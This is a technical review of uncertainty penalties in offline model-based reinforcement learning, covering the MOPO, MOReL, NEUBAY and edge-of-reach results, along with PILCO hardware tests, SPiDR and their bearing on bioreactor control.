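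Suppose five networks predict the next temperature of a reactor, each with a noise standard deviation of 0.1 °C.

| Control input | Predicted means (°C) | Highest noise level (MOPO) | Largest difference (MOReL) | Ensemble standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 79.9, 80.0, 80.1, 80.2, 80.3 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.17 |
| Unfamiliar | 79, 81, 82, 85, 88 | 0.1 | 9 | 3.2 |

MOPO's measure captures none of the disagreement in this example. It works better in practice, probably because a network that fits some of the data badly learns to predict more noise there.

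A GP's kernel makes its variance rise towards the prior value away from the data, but an ensemble's disagreement is not guaranteed to rise there. If all five networks have learned the same trend, they may continue it in the same wrong direction, and their agreement would look like certainty. However, disagreement has no built-in upper limit, so a penalty based on it can keep growing where a GP's would level off.

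Researchers use ensembles for larger problems mainly because the memory and computation needed for exact GPs grow so quickly with the amount of data. With a million recorded steps, typical for a D4RL data set, the matrix of kernel values would take up about 8 terabytes, and the fit would need about 140 billion times as much computation as with the lutein study's 192 points. Sparse GPs need less memory and computation but still have difficulty with many inputs, and HalfCheetah has 23 (17 state variables and 6 controls).

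### MOPO and MOReL

Yu and colleagues built MOPO by adding an uncertainty penalty to MBPO, an existing algorithm that trains a policy on short simulated runs starting from recorded states. Without the penalty, MBPO trained on recorded data did much better than SAC, a standard algorithm that doesn't use a model. A learned model can therefore be useful offline even when the policy is free to exploit the model's errors. Yu and colleagues report that MOPO outperformed both MBPO and earlier model-free methods on D4RL, and again on two tasks that required behaviour missing from the data.

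*MOReL* (Kidambi, Rajeswaran and colleagues, 2020) used a hard limit. According to *A Survey on Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2023), if two networks' predictions differ by more than a threshold, the simulated run moves to a state called HALT, which has a large negative reward, and stays there. The method achieved the best results of its time on standard robot tasks. Yu and colleagues argue that a gradual penalty has an advantage over this limit because it lets a policy take a few risky steps and then return to familiar states.

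The published scores don't show which design is better. Lu and colleagues list averages of 36.7 for MOPO and 64.4 for MOReL over 12 D4RL data sets, but the MOReL figure comes from a later version of the benchmark with better recorded data. Ni, Derman and colleagues (2026) list an average of 70.3 for MOPO on the later version in *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism*, though different tuning may explain some of that increase.

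### How well the penalty tracks model error

MOPO's guarantee requires a penalty large enough to bound the model's error at every input. Lu and colleagues tested whether the penalty is larger where the error is larger, which is a weaker property.

In one test, Lu and colleagues trained the networks on data from one policy and measured their errors on data from other policies. In a harder test, they used policies that exploit the model. To get these, they trained policies in the model without a penalty and selected the five whose returns the model overestimated most. They then replayed each simulated step in the real simulator to find the error in the predicted next state. The table shows the rank correlation between penalty and error, which is 1 when both rank the steps in the same order.

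| Penalty | HalfCheetah, other policies' data | HalfCheetah, exploiting policies | Hopper, other policies' data | Hopper, exploiting policies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest noise level (MOPO) | 0.78 | 0.58 | 0.71 | 0.73 |
| Largest difference (MOReL) | 0.79 | 0.58 | 0.77 | 0.75 |
| Ensemble standard deviation | 0.82 | 0.61 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| Variance of log-likelihoods | 0.13 | 0.04 | 0.36 | 0.50 |

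The first three penalties are useful but far from exact. On HalfCheetah they were clearly less reliable for the exploiting policies, the ones a penalty has to stop. In the harder test, the linear correlation between the ensemble standard deviation and squared error was 0.52 to 0.55, so the penalty explained less than a third of the variation in squared error. The last row is a measure from earlier work on control from camera images, based on how much the networks differ in the probability they give to a sampled next state. It hardly worked on HalfCheetah.

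Lu and colleagues also checked whether the penalty detects error or distance from the data. When they compared a step from the 10% with the largest errors to one from the rest, the ensemble standard deviation was higher for the first about 90% of the time. The figure was 79% when they used the 10% of steps furthest from the recorded data instead. An ensemble can therefore give a low penalty far from the data, and the model is often accurate there. This gives the policy more freedom than a GP with short length scales would, but it relies on the networks being accurate where they agree.

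The penalty weight mattered a great deal. Yu and colleagues tried weights of 1 and 5 and simulated runs of 1 and 5 steps. Lu and colleagues searched a much wider range, and also varied the type of penalty and the number of networks. They raised the average score to 65.2, from the 34.2 they got when they ran MOPO themselves. On Hopper's medium data, the score rose from 17 to 69 with a weight of 37 and simulated runs of 42 steps. Model errors in long simulated runs came in spikes and did not always accumulate, so penalizing the spikes heavily made longer runs usable.

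The search also compared the standard deviation with the variance, which is how the theoretical bound and the lutein study's penalty differ. The ensemble variance never scored well on Hopper but brought significant gains on HalfCheetah. The two penalties rank inputs almost identically, so the difference must come mainly from how steeply the penalty rises. These results give no general reason to prefer either form.

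### Failure with a perfect model

If penalties work by compensating for model error, a perfect model should make them unnecessary. Sims, Lu and colleagues (2024) tested this in *The Edge-of-Reach Problem in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* by replacing the learned model with the real simulator and keeping the rest of the training procedure. With no uncertainty, every such penalty is zero, so MOPO, MOReL and their successors become the same algorithm. The table gives average scores over each robot's medium, medium-replay and medium-expert data. MOBILE is a 2023 method that penalises disagreement about value, and RAVL is the alternative that Sims and colleagues propose.

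| Robot | MOBILE, learned model | Same method, perfect model | RAVL, learned model | RAVL, perfect model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 84.8 | 76.4 | 85.2 | 87.7 |
| Hopper | 107.7 | 31.6 | 101.3 | 103.3 |
| Walker2d | 97.6 | 7.6 | 94.9 | 97.0 |

With the perfect model, scores fell below 20 on five of the nine data sets. HalfCheetah was mostly unaffected.

The cause is the short simulated runs. These methods train a critic Q, which estimates the return from taking action a in state s, with the update

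Q(s, a) ← r + γQ(s′, π(s′))

where s′ is the next state. The update corrects the estimate at s using the current estimate at s′. To limit the accumulation of model errors, the simulated runs last only a few steps, often between one and five. Some states can be reached only at the last step of a run. Training uses the critic's estimates at those states but never corrects them. Sims and colleagues call them *edge-of-reach* states.

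Suppose a reactor's recorded temperatures range from 70 to 80 °C, each control move can change the temperature by at most 5 °C, and simulated runs last two steps. A run can reach 88 °C only at its last step, so training never simulates what happens next, even if the simulator could predict it perfectly. If the critic's initial value estimate for 88 °C is too high, the policy learns to heat the reactor. Because one network estimates all the values, raising the estimates for the states just before 88 °C tends to raise the estimate at 88 °C too, which then pushes the earlier estimates up further.

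Several measurements support this explanation. Without a penalty, the critic's estimates on D4RL grew beyond 10¹⁰. With a discount factor of 0.99, a return can be at most 100 times the largest reward per step, so false rewards could explain such estimates only if they reached about 10⁸ per step. The policies' rewards in the learned model averaged between 2 and 5, no higher than in the real simulator. The same failure occurred in a simple navigation task that Sims and colleagues built with known dynamics. Supplying the correct values at edge-of-reach states fixed it completely, although these were only 0.4% of the states in training.

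RAVL trains several critics and uses the lowest of their estimates at the next state s′. The critics disagree most at states they were not trained on, so the minimum is low there. RAVL therefore penalises uncertainty about value and needs no penalty on the model.

Sims and colleagues conclude that earlier penalties worked largely by accident, because model uncertainty is usually high at edge-of-reach states. The evidence for this last step is weaker, with correlations between MOPO's penalty and the critics' disagreement of 0.49, 0.43 and 0.27 on the three data sets they checked. A more direct test would simulate with the perfect model but keep the penalty from the learned ensemble. If the scores recovered, the penalty would have to be correcting something other than model error.

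The result also doesn't show that model error is harmless. Sims and colleagues acknowledge that models of the D4RL robots are very accurate, and they recommend combining RAVL with a model penalty where errors are larger. Errors may well be larger for a GP fitted to a few dozen batches. The result may not apply to every earlier method as originally used. *A Clean Slate for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that the MOReL paper claims its method doesn't need such short runs.

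### Simulations that run to the end

The lutein study simulated complete batches of six decisions. The batch ends after the sixth, so there is no future return to estimate from its final state, and at every earlier state the critic learns from what happens next in the simulation. The edge-of-reach problem therefore can't explain a benefit of the penalty in that study.

An unknown share of the improvement on D4RL came from correcting a problem that six-step batches don't have, so the size of that improvement does not reliably indicate how much ζ contributes in a bioreactor.

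The problem could return with longer processes. The computation needed to sample a consistent GP function grows with the cube of the number of steps, so a designer might split the 144-step polymerisation batches of Tan and colleagues into short simulated runs. A penalty on the GP's variance might then appear to correct model error when it is actually compensating for an untrained critic. Chan and colleagues penalised uncertainty about the return itself in their start-up controllers, which is closer to RAVL's approach.

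### Training across many models without a penalty

Ni and colleagues question whether a penalty is needed. Their method, NEUBAY, trains 100 networks and treats each as a possible version of the real system. Each simulated run uses a single network from start to finish, and the policy is trained to maximise average return across the networks. The policy has a memory, so it can use early results to identify which version it is controlling and adapt.

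The NEUBAY paper illustrates the idea with two slot machines. The data cover only the first, which pays out half the time. With a large enough penalty for uncertainty, a policy always plays the first machine. NEUBAY's policy briefly tries the second and keeps playing it only if it pays better. If the second machine is worse, the policy wastes a few plays out of 100. This argument for trying unfamiliar actions is less convincing for a reactor, where a single try at an unfamiliar coolant temperature could cause a runaway reaction.

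NEUBAY still uses uncertainty, but to decide when a simulated run should end. A run stops when the networks' disagreement exceeds the highest value found in the recorded data. On 21 of the 23 tasks that allow 1,000 steps, the longest quarter of the runs lasted at least 64 steps, and the longest single run lasted between 256 and 1,000. Long runs also reduce the edge-of-reach problem, because the critic's estimate at the end of a run then has less weight in the value at the start. With a discount factor of 0.99, that weight is 0.95 after 5 steps, 0.53 after 64 and 0.006 after 512. When Ni and colleagues lowered the limit on disagreement to the 90th percentile of the values in the data, the average D4RL score fell from 80.1 to 22.5, and the critics' estimates were far too high.

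They also added a penalty to NEUBAY, scaled so that a weight of 1 subtracts one unit of reward at an input with average disagreement.

| Benchmark | No penalty | Weight 0.04 | Weight 0.2 | Weight 1 | Weight 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D4RL robots, 12 data sets | 80.1 | 79.8 | 80.4 | 73.1 | 57.4 |
| NeoRL robots, 9 data sets | 64.7 | 61.5 | 59.8 | 58.3 | 42.5 |
| Robot hand, 3 data sets | 42.2 | 33.7 | 34.2 | 38.1 | 34.1 |
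| Ant in a maze, 4 data sets | 43.2 | 5.0 | 3.2 | 4.2 | 12.0 |

On average, the penalty did not help. But Ni and colleagues had tuned the other settings for the version without a penalty, which disadvantages the penalised versions. A large penalty weight can also make performance worse on Hopper and Walker2d, where a run ends when the robot falls. If the penalty exceeds the reward at most steps, falling early gives a better score. In a batch of fixed length, a policy can't avoid the penalty by ending the run early.

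The averages also don't show the large gains on some data sets. A penalty raised the score from 54 to 106 on Hopper's medium data and from 25 to 48 on its random data. The best penalty weight differed between these two data sets.

*Offline Policy Optimization with Posterior Sampling* (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) also avoids an uncertainty penalty. Its method, PSPO, draws simulated steps from ten networks and gives more weight to the networks whose predictions agree with the critic's current estimates. PSPO's average score over 18 D4RL data sets was 91.2, compared with 88.2 for PMDB, a method that guards against unfavourable models. The reported p-value of 0.029 is for a one-sided test, and a two-sided test would give about 0.06.

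PSPO is cautious in another way, because it penalises the policy for choosing actions that differ from those in the data. Removing this penalty lowered the scores by between 5% and 79%. Giving all ten networks equal weight also lowered them, by up to 68%. On HalfCheetah, the weights were so uneven that the method relied on the equivalent of only one or two networks. PSPO's models also consistently predicted higher returns than the policies achieved. An engineer therefore could not treat the predicted return as a safe minimum, although Lin and colleagues present the overprediction as a sign that the method is not too pessimistic.

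### Better-targeted pessimism

Other researchers have kept the penalty and tried to improve it. VIPO, a 2025 method, penalises inconsistency in the value function. Fang and colleagues penalise the spread of value estimates and also stop simulated runs that enter unfamiliar states. They report the clearest gains where data are sparse or the dynamics are irregular.

*Regularized Offline Policy Optimization with Posterior Hybrid Bayesian Belief* (Lin, Wang and Zheng, 2026) combines averaging with pessimism. At each step, the method takes the k models that predict the lowest values, q₁ to q_k, and averages those values with weights proportional to exp(−qᵢ/λ). If three models predict values of 10, 12 and 14 and λ is 2, the weights are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, and the result is 10.8. A plain average would be 12 and the worst case 10. Increasing k can only raise the estimate or leave it unchanged, so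 a smaller k makes the method more cautious. Unlike a variance penalty, this method ignores disagreement that has no effect on value.

The next table compares the two approaches on the 12 D4RL data sets the studies share. The PSPO and PMDB averages come from the individual results of Lin, Zhang and colleagues, and the others come from Ni and colleagues.

| Method | How it handles uncertainty | Average score |
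|---|---|---|
| MOPO (2020) | Penalty on predicted noise | 70.3 |
| PMDB | Guards against unfavourable models | 79.9 |
| MOBILE (2023) | Penalty on disagreement about value | 80.0 |
| NEUBAY (2026) | No penalty, but stops uncertain runs | 80.1 |
| VIPO (2025) | Penalty on inconsistent values | 83.6 |
| PSPO (2026) | No penalty on uncertainty, but stays near recorded actions | 84.0 |

The best methods on each side score almost the same on D4RL. On NeoRL, where the data cover a narrower range of behaviour, VIPO scores 73.3 and NEUBAY scores 64.7.

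Average scores do not fully measure deployment risk. On Walker2d's medium data, NEUBAY averaged 106.4 and VIPO 93.1, but the standard deviation across training runs was 23.0 for NEUBAY and 1.8 for VIPO. A factory that deploys one policy may prefer VIPO's lower but more predictable score. Ni and colleagues themselves suggest restoring the penalty where safety is critical.

They also chose NEUBAY's settings for each data set by testing the trained policies in the real simulator, which they describe as common practice in this field. An engineer can't do that with a plant, because testing a policy there is the deployment that the penalty is supposed to make safe. The scores of all these methods may therefore be higher than a user without a test environment would get.

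### Sampling Gaussian process functions with and without a penalty

The lutein study already had the main components of NEUBAY. Each simulated batch followed one consistent function drawn from the GP, and the policy was a recurrent network. Without the penalty (ζ = 0), the method would average over plausible processes much as NEUBAY does, although it would still have its back-offs. The study did not include this run, which would show whether averaging over GP functions is enough on its own.

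Whether a policy needs a penalty probably depends on the data. Ni and colleagues sorted their 33 data sets by quality and coverage. NEUBAY was among the best methods on 5 of the 7 with medium quality and moderate coverage, but on only 3 of the 15 with medium quality and narrow coverage. A policy trained on data as broad as the lutein study's might need little or no penalty. Plant records that cluster around a few recipes are more like the narrow data sets, where a penalty is the safer choice.

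Averaging also works only if the sampled functions reflect the danger. If no recorded batch was heavily overfed, few if any functions drawn from the GP will show that overfeeding kills the culture, so training without a penalty won't teach the policy to avoid it. The GP's variance is still high at those feed rates, so a large enough ζ would keep the policy away from them.

A policy also has less opportunity to adapt during a batch. The robots' runs last up to 1,000 steps, so a policy can use a few of them to find out how the robot responds. The lutein controller makes six decisions, and a third of the batch may be over by the time it has learned how the culture reacts to strong light. In the simulated tasks, the value of memory varied widely. Removing it lowered NEUBAY's average from 80.1 to 75.8 on the D4RL robots and from 43.2 to 1.3 for the ant in a maze, but raised it from 64.7 to 66.8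 on the NeoRL robots.

NEUBAY's rule for stopping uncertain runs would be awkward to apply to the lutein study, where nearly all of the reward comes at the end of the batch. A simulated batch that stops on day three has collected almost no reward, so the critic would have to estimate the rest of the return from a state where the simulation never continues. This is how the edge-of-reach problem starts. A variance penalty lets every simulated batch run to the end.

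## Tests on physical equipment

Deisenroth and Rasmussen introduced PILCO in 2011, and it has since learned to control several real machines from very little data, using a GP model. PILCO includes the model's uncertainty in its predictions but doesn't subtract it from the reward, so its success on hardware is only indirect evidence that an uncertainty penalty works. Tests on race cars and a walking robot provide more direct evidence.

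### How PILCO learns

Deisenroth, Fox and Rasmussen (2015), in *Gaussian Processes for Data-Efficient Learning in Robotics and Control*, describe the method in full. It starts by applying random control inputs and recording what the machine does. It then fits one GP per state variable to predict how much that variable changes from one step to the next. Far from the data, the GP predicts no change. If a coolant temperature of 400 K were far from the data, for example, the model would predict that the reactor stays at its present temperature.

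PILCO does not simulate individual runs. It describes the state at each step by a normal distribution, works out the matching distribution of control inputs, and passes both through the GP. The exact result is not normal, so PILCO uses moment matching to approximate it by another normal distribution. Apart from noise, the variance of the predicted change Δ is

Var(Δ) = E[σ²(z)] + Var[μ(z)]

The first term is the GP's variance, averaged over the likely inputs. The second term comes from not knowing the exact state of the process. Suppose a culture grows by half at each step, its current biomass has a standard deviation of 0.1 g/L, and the GP's σ is 0.05 g/L everywhere. After one step the standard deviation is √(0.15² + 0.05²) = 0.16 g/L, and after two it is 0.24 g/L.

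This calculation treats the model's errors at different steps as independent. Deisenroth and colleagues acknowledge that this can understate the uncertainty, but add that moment matching usually overstates it.

The objective is the sum of the expected costs E[c(xₜ)] over the run. If m and S are the mean and variance of a predicted state and φ is one of the policy's parameters, then the gradient of the expected cost at that step is

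dE[c]/dφ = (∂E[c]/∂m)(dm/dφ) + (∂E[c]/∂S)(dS/dφ)

PILCO calculates both terms exactly for its normal approximation, so a standard optimiser can adjust hundreds of parameters. Once the optimiser converges, the policy runs on the machine. PILCO then adds the new data, refits the GPs and repeats the process.

Uncertainty affects training through the second term. Changing the policy changes the variance of the states it is predicted to reach, and the cost function determines whether more variance is good or bad.

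In a simulated test, PILCO had to swing up a pole attached to a moving cart and balance it. It succeeded 94.52% of the time with the full GP and never when it used only the GP's mean and ignored the variance. Deisenroth and colleagues attribute the failure to the random early data, which contain few states near the target. Long predictions from the mean are then essentially arbitrary and end far from the target, where the gradient almost vanishes. The test measured whether PILCO learned the task, not whether it stayed within safety limits.

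### When uncertainty lowers the expected cost

PILCO's usual cost depends on the distance d from the target state:

c = 1 − exp(−d²/2w²)

The cost is 0 at the target and levels off at 1 far away, and the width w sets how quickly it rises. For a single state variable whose predicted mean is a distance D from the target, with variance S, the expected cost is

E[c] = 1 − [w/√(w² + S)] · exp(−D²/(2(w² + S)))

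The table gives its value for w = 1.

| Distance of the mean from the target | No uncertainty | Standard deviation 1 | Standard deviation 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.00 | 0.29 | 0.55 |
| 1 | 0.39 | 0.45 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 0.86 | 0.74 | 0.70 |
| 3 | 0.99 | 0.93 | 0.82 |

Near the target, uncertainty raises the expected cost because most deviations move the state farther away. Far from the target, the cost is already close to its maximum, so deviations away from the target add little. A wider distribution also makes it more likely that the state lands near the target, where the cost is much lower. Extra variance therefore lowers the expected cost when D exceeds √(w² + S). With the squared-error cost of Murray-Smith and Sbarbaro, by contrast, a given variance adds the same amount at every distance.

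Deisenroth and colleagues present this as an advantage because the policy explores when it has no good option and becomes cautious once it has one. A failed experiment with a pole on a cart wastes a few seconds. A reactor far from its setpoint is more dangerous, and this cost function would then favour control inputs with unknown effects.

They also mention adding κ times the standard deviation of the cost to the objective to encourage further exploration. PILCO minimises the objective, so exploration requires a negative κ, while a positive κ would penalise uncertainty. In the bottom row of the table, the cost has a standard deviation of 0.30 when the state has a standard deviation of 2. A κ above 0.57 would therefore make the certain state preferable to the gamble. But the penalty would not make the policy avoid certain failure, which has a cost of almost 1 and no uncertainty.

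### Learning on real machines

*Model-Based Policy Search Using Monte Carlo Gradient Estimation with Real Systems Application* (Amadio, Dalla Libera and colleagues, 2021) replaced PILCO's normal distributions with 400 simulated runs. Its method, MC-PILCO, draws each next state as μ + σε, where ε is a random number that doesn't depend on the policy. The simulated cost is then an ordinary function of the policy's parameters that the computer can differentiate. This works with any kernel and with predictions that split into separate groups. Unlike the method in the lutein study, MC-PILCO does not add each draw to the data, so it also treats errors at different steps as independent.

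| Method and machine | Task | Learning time on the machine | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| PILCO, cart and pole | Swing up the pole and balance it | 17.5 s | Learned the task |
| PILCO, robot arm costing $370 | Stack five foam blocks | 50 s per block, 230 s in total | Blocks ended close to their targets, roughly within the noise |
| MC-PILCO, pendulum on a motorised rotating arm | Swing up the pendulum and balance it | 3 to 6 trials of 3 s | Learned the task with all three kernels tried |
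| MC-PILCO, ball on a tilting plate | Bring the ball to the centre | 11.33 s | From ten starting points, the ball stopped within 1.5 cm of the centre |

The robot arm had no sensors in its joints, and tapping its base made the gripper swing in a radius of about 2 cm. PILCO had only a depth camera to locate the block. It chose a control input twice a second, so ten five-second trials gave about 100 rows of data per block, compared with 192 in the lutein study. These results show that GPs can learn usable models of real, noisy equipment from the small amount of data that a few dozen batches provide.

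On the rotating pendulum, MC-PILCO needed fewer trials when its kernel included more knowledge of the system: six with a squared exponential kernel, four after adding a polynomial kernel, and three with a kernel based on the equations of motion. Amadio and colleagues show one learning sequence per kernel, so chance may account for some of the difference, but the kernels ranked in the same order in their larger simulated test.

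Two of the experiments had something like a safety constraint. To protect the pendulum rig, Amadio and colleagues added a cost for turning the arm more than 135° either way, and the arm stayed within those limits in all 13 learning trials. Thirteen trials without a violation are still compatible with a violation rate of up to 21%. In another PILCO study, Deisenroth and colleagues added a cost for hitting obstacles, which was enough to prevent any collision, even during training. They report that the early policies kept well away from the obstacles while the model was uncertain.

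In both cases, a wide prediction near a limit overlaps the forbidden region, which raises its expected cost. The cost therefore penalises uncertainty only near a limit. The method of Polymenakos and colleagues relies on the same overlap to check a PILCO policy before it runs.

Most industrial plants could not use the trial-and-error learning that worked on these machines. Every method in the table began with exploratory movements and improved through failed attempts. In early trials on the plate, the ball sometimes hit the edge, and Amadio and colleagues kept the data up to the collision. Ten trials took the robot arm 50 seconds, but ten lutein batches would take 60 days, and each failure would waste a culture.

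### Safety margins on vehicles

In *Cautious Model Predictive Control using Gaussian Process Regression* (2017), Hewing, Kabzan and Zeilinger use a GP to predict the errors of a standard physical model of a car. The controller carries the GP's uncertainty forward over its planning horizon and narrows the permitted region accordingly, to keep the car away from its limits. Suppose a small car must stay within 15 cm of the centre line and its predicted position has a standard deviation of 3 cm. With the usual 95% margin of 1.64 standard deviations, the controller plans to stay within about 10 cm.

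They ran the controller on remote-controlled race cars and report better performance and safety than with a controller that used only the physical model. This result supports GP-based control as a whole but doesn't isolate the variance's contribution, because the GP also corrected the predicted mean, and a more accurate prediction would keep the car on the track even without a safety margin. Separating the two effects would require testing a third controller with the GP's correction but no margin.

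*L4acados* (2024) describes software that makes such controllers fast enough for real-time use, and reports running one on a 1:24 miniature car and on a full-scale test vehicle. Its comparison of constraint violations comes from simulation, where a controller using the uncorrected physical model broke the track limits.

Variance can also guide exploration instead of penalising uncertainty. Floch, Péni and Tóth (2025), in *Gaussian-Process-based Adaptive Tracking Control with Dynamic Active Learning for Autonomous Ground Vehicles*, tested a GP-based controller on a real one-tenth-scale car. They used the GP's mean to correct steering and speed, and its variance to plan manoeuvres that yield informative data.

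### Penalising disagreement between simulators

As, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *SPiDR*, made the most direct test of an uncertainty penalty on hardware, although they did not use a GP. They train robots entirely in simulation, with a standard technique called *domain randomisation*, which varies physical properties such as friction from one simulated run to the next. At each step, SPiDR also asks n simulators with different properties for the next state and adds up the variances of their answers:

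v = Var(x₁) + Var(x₂) + …

with one term per state variable. It adds λv to a safety cost, which must stay below a fixed budget on average, and leaves the reward unchanged.

Suppose the budget is 10. A slow gait has a simulated safety cost of 6 and an uncertainty cost of 3, for a total of 9. A faster gait has the same safety cost but an uncertainty cost of 5, so its total of 11 is over the budget regardless of its reward. If uncertainty were instead a penalty on the reward, a sufficiently fast gait could earn enough to offset it. SPiDR gives no advantage to the more certain of two gaits that are both within the budget.

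As and colleagues compared SPiDR with plain domain randomisation, which is the same training procedure without the penalty. The lutein study lacks this comparison. They tested each policy five times on a remote-controlled race car and ten times on a Unitree Go1, a four-legged robot. On both machines, SPiDR kept the measured safety cost within the budget. Domain randomisation met the budget in simulation but far exceeded it on the real machines. They got the same result when they repeated the Go1 test with PPO, the algorithm used in the lutein study.

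The penalty reduced performance very little. On the Go1, both methods lost a similar amount of reward when moved from simulation to the real robot. On the car, SPiDR received more reward because policies without the penalty drove too fast and overshot the target. An older robust method, RAMU, followed its commands in only 12% of the Go1 trials and fell in the rest, while SPiDR never fell. However, As and colleagues ran RAMU with its default settings, which may not have suited the robot.

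There were too few trials to establish a low failure rate. For any one policy, ten trials without a fall are compatible with a failure rate of up to 26%. The budget applies to the average cost, so a policy can meet it and still have an occasional bad run. The hardware tests also did not include domain randomisation with a stricter budget, which might have produced similar caution without measuring uncertainty.

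SPiDR penalises the variance, as the lutein study does, although the usual bound on lost return leads to a penalty on the standard deviation. To justify using the variance, As and colleagues assume that the standard deviation s of the simulators' predictions is at least some positive constant c everywhere. Then s is at most s²/c, so a large enough multiple of the variance is at least as large as the standard deviation penalty. The multiple grows as c shrinks, and with c = 0.05 their bound multiplies the variance by 40. In practice, they choose the penalty weight λ by experiment.

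Their bound also contains a term for differences between the real robot and the whole range of simulators, which more simulation cannot reduce. If every simulator leaves out the same motor delay, the simulators will agree, and v will be small where all of them are wrong. Li and Lee gave the same warning about GPs fitted to simulated data.

### Delays, hidden states and faulty sensors

The lutein study gave its policy exact, immediate measurements of every state variable. Amadio and colleagues instead tested a simulated cart-pole controller that received only noisy position readings and had to estimate velocities from them.

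Each velocity in the GP's training data was calculated from the positions just before and just after it. The controller could not use future positions while running, so it calculated velocity from past ones and smoothed the result with a filter. Together, these two steps delayed the velocity by about 38 milliseconds, slightly more than one control step.

A policy trained on the GP's exact simulated velocities and one trained on velocities put through the same filter did equally well on the model. In 400 runs on the simulated cart, the policy trained with the filter always succeeded, while the other failed several times. A penalty on σ would not have prevented these failures, because the GP predicted the motion well and the error was in the information the policy received.

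Biomass measurements can have a similar problem if a laboratory takes an hour to analyse each sample. The same solution would work in the lutein study's method, where the policy could receive hour-old biomass values during simulation. This would require knowing the delay, but the GP could stay the same.

Another option is to learn from positions alone, since a few recent positions determine the velocity. *Learning Control from Raw Position Measurements* (2023) tested a velocity-free version of MC-PILCO on the real rotating pendulum. That version learned the swing-up at the sixth trial, as the standard version did with the same type of kernel.

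A faulty sensor can make σ misleading. Suppose a thermometer sticks at 80 °C while the reactor heats to 88 °C. The controller evaluates the GP at 80 °C, where the GP has plenty of data, so σ is low and neither a penalty nor a limit on σ has any effect. But the GP can still help detect the fault. If it predicts a rise to 82 °C with a standard deviation of 0.4 °C, including noise, a reading of 80 °C is five standard deviations below the prediction.

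Comparing predictions with measurements can also reveal that the process has changed. D'Souza, Pant and Fischmeister (2025), in *Tractable Stochastic Hybrid Model Predictive Control using Gaussian Processes for Repetitive Tasks*, consider a vehicle that drives from asphalt onto snow. A GP fitted to asphalt data has a low σ at ordinary speeds and steering angles, even on snow. They therefore fit one GP per surface and use the prediction errors to identify the current surface. In simulation, this improved tracking up to threefold over repeated runs, even when the surfaces changed. The same method could distinguish known conditions in a plant, such as a clean and a fouled heat exchanger, but it would need data from each.

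Finally, a real controller has to finish its calculations on time. *L4acados* reports simulations in which even a controller with the exact equations broke some soft constraints, and attributes this to delays and to stopping the optimisation early. A trained policy has an advantage here because it is optimised in advance, and a small neural network takes very little time to evaluate.

### Evidence from process plants

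The process studies closest to this method, by Mowbray and colleagues, Tan and colleagues, Chan and colleagues, and Li and Lee, all used simulated plants and report no trials on a physical reactor. They therefore provide no field evidence that a GP variance penalty makes a policy safer on a chemical or biological process. Plant trials may exist outside these studies, including unpublished ones run by companies.

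Scampicchio and colleagues write that GP-based predictive control has had many successful applications, but they leave reinforcement learning out of their review. The nearest industrial example for a trained policy is the throttle valve of a combustion engine, which Deisenroth and colleagues mention that another group controlled using PILCO. A throttle valve responds quickly and engineers can repeat a failed test within seconds, so it has more in common with the laboratory robots than with a six-day culture.

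Small laboratory bioreactors running in parallel would be practical for a first trial. Each of 24 vessels could run one six-day batch, half under a policy trained with the penalty and half under one trained without it, with back-offs tuned separately for each policy. If the yield of identical batches has a standard deviation of 5%, the difference between the two groups' average yields would have a standard error of about 2%, so a 5% loss of yield from exploiting the model's errors would probably be visible. Twelve batches per group could also reveal a large difference in constraint violations, such as one in twelve against eight in twelve, but could not show that either policy meets a target of one failure in a thousand.
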